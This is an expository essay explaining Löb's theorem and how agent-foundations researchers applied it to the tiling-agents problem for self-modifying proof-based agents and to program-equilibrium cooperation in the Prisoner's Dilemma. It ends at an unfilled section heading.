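# Löb's theorem and provability logic in tiling agents and modal combat: what the borrowed mathematics made easy and what it distorted

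## Löb's theorem and the two problems it was applied to

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. It is usually stated for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers: if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ.

Between about 2010 and 2016, a small group of researchers applied Löb's theorem to two problems in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised programs that make decisions. Many of the researchers had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The first problem was whether a program that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that reasons as it does. The second was whether two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a game where the usual theory predicts that they will not.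 In a passage reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in the group, explained that its papers kept citing the 1955 theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

### Two problems about programs that reason about programs

Suppose a program controls a valve in a chemical plant and opens it only after finding a proof that opening is safe. The program may replace itself with a faster one that follows the same rule, but it must first prove that the replacement will open the valve only when safe. The original program can easily prove from the replacement's code that the replacement opens the valve only after finding a proof that opening is safe. But it still lacks the step from "there is a proof that opening is safe" to "opening is safe".

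A person who trusts the axioms takes that step without noticing, but a program that may rely only on proofs from those axioms cannot always take it. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent is a program that chooses actions, and an agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve building more agents of the same design. The LessWrong forum's page *Tiling agents* treats trust in a successor as a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) begins from the same question and obstacle.

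The second problem starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting either way. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should still cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*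 (2014) that it remains controversial.

In another version of the game, the players submit computer programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. One simple program cooperates only if the opponent's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev showed in a draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, that two copies of this program are in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, a player who submits anything else against it earns at most 1, instead of the 2 that a copy would have earned. But changing a single comment in one copy makes both programs defect.

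A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither run finishes. Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is not obvious because each needs a proof about the other.

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

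PA has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, a handful of axioms governing them, and the principle of induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel replaced formulas with numbers. In a toy version of his method, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the symbol = has the number 2, and these numbers become the exponents of successive primes. The formula 0=0 then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Lists of formulas get codes in a similar way, so every proof has a code too, and "p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x" becomes a relation between two numbers that arithmetic can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes this relation as Proof(p, x). The sentence "there is a number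 p such that Proof(p, x)" expresses that the formula with code x is provable. When x is the code of φ, logicians shorten this sentence to □φ. Many other codings would work, and Halbach and Visser observe in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that logicians want results that hold for any reasonable coding.

The symbols ⊢ and □ are easy to confuse because both concern provability. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, ⊢ φ is a claim we make from outside the system that a PA proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when such a proof exists, and it can appear as a line in a PA proof. So ⊢ □φ → φ means that PA proves the conditional □φ → φ, which is a statement about numbers. This is much stronger than our own belief that PA's theorems are true.

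A system is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, written ⊥. A sound system is consistent, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. A system's reflection principle is the statement, within the system, that whatever it proves is true, written □φ → φ for every φ.

Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

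- **D1.** If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- **D3.** ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any such calculation. D2 holds because anyone with proofs of φ → χ and φ can join them and add χ as the last line. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out within PA. D1 applies only to theorems, so it does not imply that PA proves φ → □φ, and in general PA does not. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed five conditions, four of them from a 1939 book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, but Halbach and Visser note that D1, D2 and D3 are enough.

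The last ingredient is a self-referential sentence, which the diagonal lemma supplies: for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. According to Smoryński's history, Gödel produced one case of the lemma in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser made the general version explicit in 1939.

Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). To construct it, let sub(k, l) be the code of the formula obtained by taking the formula with code k and replacing its variable a with the number l. Let f be the code of the formula "if the formula with code sub(a, a) is provable, then φ". Replacing a with f in this formula gives ψ, the sentence "if the formula with code sub(f, f) is provable, then φ". By the definition of sub, the code of ψ is sub(f, f), so PA proves the equivalence. Programmers use the same trick to write a quine,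 a program that prints its own source code. Slepnev's draft relies on the computing version, Kleene's recursion theorem, to let programs search for proofs about themselves.

### The proof

Suppose that ⊢ □φ → φ. The task is to derive ⊢ φ.

1. ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from line 2.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 3.
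5. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 from line 4.
6. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ □φ → φ, the hypothesis.
9. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ⊢ ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. ⊢ □ψ, by D1 from line 10.
12. ⊢ φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The hypothesis first appears at line 8. Everything above it holds for any φ, including false ones. Löb himself pointed to a paradox in ordinary language that uses similar reasoning. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what B asserts holds, and so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then A is true, which is what B asserts. So B is true, and hence A is true, whatever A was. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument no longer proves everything, because the step from "φ is provable" to φ needs a premise, which is the hypothesis introduced at line 8.

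Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When φ is ⊥, the hypothesis becomes ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proves it, then by Löb's theorem PA also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

A system can be consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, one example is PA with the false axiom □⊥ added. If this enlarged system proved a contradiction, PA alone would prove "not □⊥", which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the enlarged system is consistent, but it proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, when no number does.

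One can also add true axioms. PA+0 is PA itself, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. The added axioms make it possible to prove that certain sentences are *not* provable in a weaker system. PA proves that 0 is not 1, but it cannot prove that PA has no proof of 0=1, because that is equivalent to PA's consistency. PA+1 can prove it. More generally, if PA refutes φ, then PA+1 proves that PA does not prove φ, since a proof of φ and the refutation would together give a proof of ⊥. Löb's theorem still applies to these stronger systems. PA+1 satisfies the derivability conditions for its own provability predicate, so it cannot prove its own consistency either.

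### Why the theorem surprises

Let φ be an unsettled conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician who trusts PA will accept that *if* PA proves φ, then φ holds, without knowing whether φ is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this conditional, □φ → φ, only if it also proves φ. The converse is trivial, because if PA proves φ, it proves every conditional that has φ as its conclusion. PA therefore proves its own reliability about φ exactly when it proves φ, and the assurance is then unnecessary.

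In a 1933 paper that Halbach and Visser quote, Gödel had already remarked that no system containing arithmetic can prove its reflection principle in general, because the instance for a false equation would give a proof of the system's consistency. His remark left open whether a system might prove the principle for some undecided sentences, and Löb's theorem shows that it cannot do so for any of them.

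A program that acts on proofs does not fit this account, because its design can make □φ → φ true. *AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev 2010) isolates this effect in a puzzle. A program A has access to its own source code and searches all proofs up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that A returns 1, it returns 1; otherwise it returns 0. The puzzle is to work out which value A returns.

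Without the length limit, Löb's theorem implies that A returns 1, although both answers look self-consistent at first. Let φ be "A returns 1". A's code guarantees that if a proof of φ exists, A will find it and return 1, and PA can prove this. So ⊢ □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ φ. A therefore finds a proof of φ and returns 1. With the limit in place, the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. No similar argument works for the answer 0, because A does not return 0 on finding a proof that it will.

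Löb's theorem helps in modal combat, where programs cooperate if they find a proof of cooperation. Their code makes □φ → φ provable, where φ says that they cooperate, and the theorem then gives a proof of φ. In the tiling problem the theorem is an obstacle, because an agent that wants to approve a successor needs □φ → φ for claims it has not yet proved, and PA proves this conditional only when it also proves φ.

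### From Henkin's question to the 2013 workshop

Gödel's 1931 sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. He wanted to know whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable, or whether the system can neither prove nor refute it. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Henkin, reviewing the reply, objected that Kreisel's formulas did not really express it. Löb gave the accepted answer in 1955, which is that Henkin's sentence is provable. If η is equivalent to □η, then ⊢ □η → η, and so ⊢ η by Löb's theorem. Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general theorem. Halbach and Visser report that Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the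 referee. In the 1970s logicians used Löb's conditions to build the modal logic GL, which treats "it is provable that" as an operator on sentences.

Slepnev's 2010 post added a second puzzle, in which programs A and B each search for a proof that both return the same value. He offered a tentative proof that they would cooperate, warning that he had been studying the subject for four days. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) describes the work that followed. In 2012 LaVictoire tried to formalise a decision theory due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Slepnev found a fatal flaw that followed from Löb's theorem, and LaVictoire repaired it by letting his program move between formal systems of different strength. LaVictoire taught the construction at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, where the participants simplified it into a general class of programs. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote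 software to compute how such programs play against one another, and near the end of the workshop Paul Christiano devised PrudentBot, the central program of the paper published in January 2014. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wrote up the successor problem in 2013.

### What the borrowing required

Löb's theorem is about formulas, and it can fail when its conditions are not met, as Kreisel's reply to Henkin shows. In a simpler version suggested by Henkin, t is the code of the sentence "t ≠ t, and the sentence with code t is provable", and x is called "provable*" if x ≠ t and x is provable. PA proves that a sentence is provable* exactly when PA proves the sentence, so the new predicate picks out the right sentences. Yet the sentence with code t says that it is itself provable*, and PA refutes it, since t ≠ t is false. Löb's answer fails for this predicate because, as Halbach and Visser point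 out, it violates D2. The theorem also requires □ to cover proofs of every length, and the system that proves □φ → φ must be the system that □ is about.

A real program stops searching for proofs at some point, but Barasz and colleagues replaced programs with formulas of PA and put no limit on the length of proofs. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and defend it by noting that versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs are well known to logicians. It is less clear how long the proofs must be in the bounded versions, which Levine lists as an open problem in 2026. The successor problem departs from real agents by assuming that an agent acts only on what it can prove. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he gave no positive result on that basis.

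A result about agents can therefore be a fact about the agents or about the changes made to the problem, and we can't tell which from the proof alone. To find out, we can ask what the borrowed theorem assumes, what the researchers changed in the agent problem to meet that assumption, and whether the conclusion still holds without that change.

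## The Löbian obstacle: why a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor like itself

The valve program that tries to replace itself is an informal example of a model that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The most direct way to specify a tiling design runs into the Löbian obstacle.

### The model and the missing step

An agent in the model has a theory T, which contains PA, and a goal G, which is a sentence about how the world turns out. The agent performs an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. One possible action is for this agent, the parent, to build another agent, the successor, with the same theory, goal and rule.

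Let Do(b) stand for "the successor performs action b". Before building the successor, the parent needs a proof that whatever the successor does leads to G. Since the successor may also do nothing, the model accepts an action that either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance, and the parent must prove separately that an idle successor is harmless. This makes no difference to the argument, so G will cover both outcomes here. Three formulas matter, where ∀b means "for every action b" and □ refers to proofs in T:

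1. ∀b (Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G))
2. ∀b (Do(b) → G)
3. ∀b (□(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G))

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's source code, which contains the rule that the successor acts only on proofs. The parent needs line 2, and line 3 would let it derive line 2 from line 1. If the successor does b, then by line 1 there is a proof in T that b leads to G, and by line 3 b does lead to G.

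Line 3 is a reflection principle for T, restricted to sentences of the form "if the successor does b, then G". Suppose T proves it, and pick any action, say number 17. Then T proves □(Do(17) → G) → (Do(17) → G), and Löb's theorem gives a proof in T of Do(17) → G. The same argument works for any other action, so T proves that every action leads to the goal, including the disastrous ones, and the successor's rule permits them all. The successor will do whatever it considers first. If that action ruins the goal, and T can prove both that the successor takes it and that G fails, then T proves both G and its negation.

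A consistent T can therefore prove line 3 only if it can already prove, for each action, what line 3 was supposed to supply. T might still derive line 2 without using line 3, and several of the exceptions below work that way.

### A valve with two kinds of successor

Suppose each notch on the valve adds 2 bar of pressure and the pipe withstands 7 bar, so setting n is safe when 2n ≤ 7. An operator will ask the successor for some setting n, and the successor will open the valve to n if and only if it finds a proof in T that 2n ≤ 7. The parent wants to prove that the valve will never open to an unsafe setting.

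Settings 0 to 3 cause no difficulty, because T proves that each of them is safe. The difficulty is with setting 4, which T proves is unsafe. The successor would open the valve to 4 only if T also proved 8 ≤ 7, which would make T inconsistent. To show that the successor will refuse a request for setting 4, the parent must therefore show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. So the parent rejects a successor that would never make a mistake if T is consistent.

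Gödel's theorem is enough here because T refutes the claim that setting 4 is safe. Löb's theorem covers the harder case of a setting whose safety T can neither prove nor refute. T cannot prove the statement "if T proves this setting safe, then it is safe" in that case either.

Now suppose the parent knows that the operator will make a single request, for setting 3. It can reason as follows:

1. T proves 6 ≤ 7 by direct calculation.
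2. T proves, from the successor's code and the known request, that the successor will either open the valve to 3 or leave it shut.
3. So T proves that any opening of the valve will be safe.

No obstacle arises, because the parent had already calculated that 6 ≤ 7 and never had to infer it from "T proves 6 ≤ 7". The argument doesn't use the successor's search for a proof.

### Why the parent may not look ahead

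The obstacle depends on four premises: the agents act only on proofs, the parent does not predict the successor's actions one by one, both agents use the same theory, and the parent must trust the successor about every statement of the relevant kind. The second premise did not hold for the single request for setting 3, because the parent could predict the successor's action. A parent could also predict actions one by one for any successor with a short list of foreseeable actions.

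Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deliberately excluded this way out. A program would usually build a successor because the successor will be better at finding good actions. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. As MIRI summarised their argument, an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and reasoning that respects it is Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People could look at how it searched through possible games and reach the well-founded but abstract belief that it was trying to win, without knowing its moves.

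In the tiling model, the principle becomes the rule that the successor's actions may appear in formulas only inside quantifiers. The parent may prove that, for every action, the successor's motors carry it out only after the successor finds a valid proof, but the parent may not run the successor to see which action it takes. This is why lines 1 to 3 begin with "for every b", and why the parent cannot simply check action 17.

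The principle is a requirement that the researchers placed on a good theory, and it does not create the obstacle by itself. In the valve example, the parent could instead build a successor that multiplies n by 2 and compares the result with 7. T proves, for every n at once, that this successor opens the valve only to safe settings, even though the parent does not know which n the operator will request. The obstacle arises only when the successor's rule refers to proofs. Designers would want such a rule where no simple calculation settles the matter, which is also where they would most like help from a smarter successor.

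### If the two theories differ

If the parent uses PA+1 and the successor uses PA, the parent can prove that PA is consistent, which is enough to show that the successor will refuse setting 4. The same argument covers every unsafe setting, since PA refutes 2n ≤ 7 whenever the inequality is false.

Suppose instead that the goal is for some search to eventually succeed. The parent then needs axioms stating that PA's conclusions are true, which is a stronger claim than that PA is consistent. A consistent theory can prove that a search succeeds when it never does. For example, PA with the false axiom □⊥ added is consistent, but it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds. PA+1 cannot rule out that PA itself has this flaw. If PA+1 could prove that PA does not prove □⊥, it could also prove that PA remains consistent when ¬□⊥ is added as an axiom. But PA with that axiom is PA+1, so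 PA+1 would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

In both cases the successor has a weaker theory than its parent, and any successor it builds must have a weaker theory still. Most of the later repairs try to avoid this loss. Giving the successor a stronger theory than the parent's theory T does not help. Every proof in T is also a proof in the stronger theory, so a parent that could prove the stronger theory trustworthy could also prove T trustworthy, and Löb's theorem would apply as before.

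### Trust in one claim at a time

A parent may be unable to rely on its successor's word even about a single sentence. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) describes a machine M that builds an assistant M′ to prove theorems for it. M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M′ reasons in the same system as M and reports that it has proved A. M still cannot act, because the report establishes only that A is provable. M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

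This is tedious, but it works, and checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for self-modifying programs, where each modification would have to carry a proof. A checker that stays in place can examine each proof as it arrives. But a parent that has been replaced by its successor can no longer check anything, so its approval has to cover proofs that nobody has found yet.

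Löb's theorem sometimes gives the parent the proof it needs to trust its successor. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. The agents are designed so that if continuing provably goes well, then it does go well. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that continuing goes well. Two FairBots cooperate through the same effect.

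But the result depends on the order in which the agents consider their options. An agent can safely consider quitting first if the promised payoff is small enough, because even if PA were inconsistent, the worst outcome would be the payoff for quitting. If it must consider exploding before it reaches a correct claim about continuing, self-trust fails, probably for the same reason that setting 4 failed. The previous agent would have to prove that its successor will find no proof in favour of exploding, which would mean proving PA consistent. The post concludes that loops of this kind are not a robust basis for Vingean reflection.

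### If an agent may act on something other than a proof

A simple way to resolve M's trouble with its assistant is to let a proof of □A permit any action that a proof of A permits. Weaver agrees that this solves the assistant's case. When M proves that the assistant has found a proof of A, M has proved □A and may act.

The change does not help a parent approve a successor. The valve's owner can prove that, for every n, *if* the successor opens the valve to n, *then* T proves 2n ≤ 7. The new rule doesn't apply, because it requires the box to be at the front of the sentence and here it is in the middle. In Weaver's smaller example of the same difficulty, M might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and it must prove one of the halves before it may act.

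Weaver shows that M cannot safely ignore boxes wherever they occur. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing the boxes that stand for "PA proves" turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects to the premise more directly. The post argues that an agent that applies its logic at all must already believe the logic is sound. This belief lies outside the logic, so the agent need not prove it, and it extends to proofs that other agents find. This fairly describes how people use PA. We can see from outside that the successor in the valve example is safe if T is sound, and we would build it.

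For a program, however, the belief must change what the program does. If its designers add the belief as an axiom, the parent reasons in a larger theory and can approve a successor that uses the old one. But a successor with the same design would also use the larger theory, and Weaver points out that no consistent extension of a system can, in general, infer A from A's provability in that same extension. If the belief is instead a rule for acting, the designers must specify which sentences containing boxes permit which actions, and the simple rules fail. So the objection shows that the parent can trust an agent confined to T, but it does not yet give a design that approves copies of itself.

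Agents that act on probabilities do not need a proof of line 2, though they raise separate problems. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. It defended the premise by arguing that proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and that the usual model of a rational agent, an expected utility maximiser, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. The premise about proof is therefore a modelling choice, and the obstacle is a result about agents that fit the model.

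### Incompleteness, faults and undecidable questions

Three more familiar limits are easy to confuse with the obstacle.

Any consistent theory with computable axioms that contains PA leaves some truths unproved. Because of this ordinary incompleteness, an agent that acts on proofs will miss some good actions. If one missing truth matters a great deal, the designers can add it as an axiom. They cannot remove the Löbian obstacle this way, because adding T's reflection principle produces a new theory, and agents using the new theory need a reflection principle for that theory too. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the limit accurately: a theory cannot establish its reflection principle as a whole unless it already proves the statements concerned. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the obstacle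 forbids "full certification of a structural successor", since a parent can certify the successor that does the multiplication, and a parent using PA+1 can certify the proof-searching successor that uses PA.

The obstacle arises even though the parent has read the successor's code and can prove that it checks proofs correctly. Weaver gives a version with only one agent, M. M finds a short proof that a statement A has a proof, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. M cannot act on A, because it would have to trust a proof in its own system without writing that proof out.

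The last of the three limits is Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result, that no universal procedure can certify improvements to an agent, and lists the Löbian obstacle as neighbouring work. The parent's task is much easier than judging every possible program, because it only has to judge one, which it wrote itself and can design to be easy to verify. But if that program is a copy of the parent, the Löbian obstacle still applies.

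### How much provability logic the argument uses

The modal logic GL is propositional, so its letters stand for whole sentences, and its formulas combine them with □ and connectives such as "and" and "if". GL can express the parent's problem for one action by letting p stand for "if the successor does action 17, then G" and asking whether □p → p is provable. For ten actions it can use ten letters. But line 3 covers every action at once, with the quantifier outside the box and the variable b inside, and GL has no variables for actions. Replacing the quantifier with a list would require the parent to go through the actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out.

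The quantifier matters, as another of Weaver's cases shows. Suppose M proves that for every n, the sentence A(n) is provable. It would like to conclude that A(n) holds for every n. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". M's system can prove that each such sentence is provable:

1. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, and the system can reproduce the calculation.
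2. If n *is* the code of such a proof, then the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

In both cases A(n) is provable. If M could conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own system consistent. So no consistent system of this kind allows that step, even though M can check each instance of A(n) by calculation. GL cannot represent the difference between proving each instance and proving the general statement.

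*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) gives a purely propositional treatment. Ahrenbach reads the box as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and studies the standard logics of knowledge and belief. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has one axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and another that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Together they imply that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach adds self-referential sentences like the one in Löb's proof, because people can reason about such sentences. Löb's theorem then holds for knowledge, and the agent knows every sentence, true or false. He finds a similar collapse in KD45, the usual logic of belief.

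Ahrenbach's account shows which assumptions about belief cause trouble. S5 alone is consistent, and the collapse comes from the added sentences, which any theory containing PA gets from the diagonal lemma. But his formulas contain no actions or goals and do not distinguish a parent from a successor. They describe a reasoner that trusts all its own conclusions, which is one part of the tiling problem. Deriving the obstacle requires Löb's theorem, the three derivability conditions behind it, and a quantifier over actions. Logicians had all of these in 1955, well before they developed GL.

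## Formal systems that let one agent approve the next

For some goals, a parent that uses PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA, but for others it needs axioms stating that PA's conclusions are true. Logicians can add such axioms repeatedly, and the simplest repair of the Löbian obstacle is to give the first agent a supply of them before it starts.

### Approval for a fixed number of generations

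Let R₀ be PA. For each n, let Rₙ₊₁ be Rₙ plus the following axiom for every formula φ(x), where □ₙ refers to proofs in Rₙ:

∀x (□ₙφ(x) → φ(x))

These axioms state that Rₙ is sound, whereas the step from PA+n to PA+(n+1) adds only the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Suppose a parent uses R₃ and its successor uses R₂. The parent can see from the successor's code that the successor does b only if R₂ proves that b leads to G. The axioms of R₃ then let the parent conclude that b leads to G. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because R₃ has no axiom about proofs in R₃.

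| Agent | Its theory | Theory of the successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | R₃ | R₂ |
| Second | R₂ | R₁ |
| Third | R₁ | R₀ |
| Fourth | R₀ | None |

The chain ends after three rewrites. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) start the same kind of chain from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and find that an agent seven levels up can rewrite itself seven times. They do not consider this satisfactory, but think it might point towards something better. Combining all the Rₙ into one theory does not help, since the first agent must still pick a particular Rₙ for its successor, which leaves n rewrites. Extending the hierarchy into the infinite ordinals also fails, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

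Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which may grow many new ones after each cut. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that every strategy eventually wins, but that PA cannot prove this even for computable strategies. PA can prove it for hydras of any fixed height, and it can prove that such a PA proof exists for every height. R₁ therefore proves the general statement. If the safety of an action depended on that statement, the third agent in the table would take the action and the fourth would not.

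The same limit affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot approve another Gödel machine with the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a proof of anything, including one in favour of the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite would do better.

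This repair answers a question about agents, but only for a known number of generations. The design does not tile, because each agent's theory is weaker than its parent's.

### Two ways to continue without end

An infinite sequence of agents needs an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, each proving the next one sound. The obvious definition is that Wₙ consists of PA plus, for every φ(x), the axiom ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)), where □ₙ₊₁ refers to proofs in Wₙ₊₁. Although this looks circular, because each theory refers to one not yet defined, Stiennon reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies the definition.

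Unfortunately, every theory on that list is inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "every Wₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves I.
2. Each Wₙ contains PA, so each Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Each Wₙ also has an axiom stating that if Wₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. So each Wₙ proves 0 = 1, which is what I asserts.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem PA proves I, and I is true. No theory on the list asserts its own reliability, but the endless list causes the same problem. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* compares a similar construction to Yablo's paradox, in which each person in an endless queue says that everyone behind them is speaking falsely. Nobody refers to themselves, yet there is no consistent way to decide who is telling the truth.

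Section 4 of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives two constructions that avoid the collapse. Herreshoff's, which researchers nicknamed "Marcello's waterfall", puts a condition in front of each axiom. Let ψ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Wₙ now consists of PA plus, for every φ(x):

ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x))

If ZF is consistent, then PA can prove ψ(0), ψ(1) and every other instance by calculation. So each Wₙ still proves the soundness of Wₙ₊₁, and each agent can approve the next. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for *every* n, so the third line of the argument above fails.

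The proof that W₀ is consistent uses a somewhat stronger theory, PA with a predicate for arithmetical truth. Suppose W₀ proves a contradiction. Then the proof uses a false axiom, which must be one of the new ones because the axioms of PA are true. So ψ(0) is true and W₁ proves something false. The same reasoning for W₁ shows that ψ(1) is true and W₂ proves something false. Continuing this way, ψ(n) is true for every n, so ZF is consistent. If W₀ really were inconsistent, PA with the truth predicate would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. ZF can reproduce everything that theory proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.

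Each agent in the line falsely believes that ZF is inconsistent. The earlier argument shows this when "every Wₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent" replaces I. Where ψ(n) holds, the axiom works as before, and where ψ(n) fails, ZF really is inconsistent and PA can prove it. Despite this false belief, the agents all keep the full strength of PA and can prove PA sound.

Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for every agent. It adds to PA a new symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number. Call the result P. For every sentence φ, P has the axiom

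κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1])

where □ refers to proofs in P, and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ replaced by κ−1. If κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially. Now suppose all the axioms hold when κ is 5. Then every theorem φ of P holds when κ is 5, so φ[κ−1] holds when κ is 6, and the axioms hold for 6 as well. By induction they hold whatever number κ stands for. P is therefore consistent, and all its theorems that do not mention κ are true.

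P can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and each use of the axiom lowers κ by one. Löb's theorem needs □φ → φ without either restriction. The agents can afford the loss of one because time passes between parent and successor. Suppose an agent acts only if P proves that the world will stay safe for κ more steps, and take κ to be 5:

1. The parent acts at step 10, so it must show that the world stays safe until step 15.
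2. The successor acts at step 11 on a proof of safety until step 11 + κ, which is step 16.
3. The parent may only conclude from this that the world stays safe until step 11 + (κ − 1), which is step 15.

That is what the parent needs, and the successor can approve a third agent in the same way. Since κ can be any number, the line of agents is safe for any number of steps.

Parent and successor now share both a theory and a rule for acting, so this comes much closer to the original question than a descending chain does. But it is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent, or why an agent should care about safety for κ steps in particular. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had shown that some endless lines of proof-based agents are possible despite the obstacle, but they did not propose either theory as something a real agent should believe.

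### The button that nobody presses

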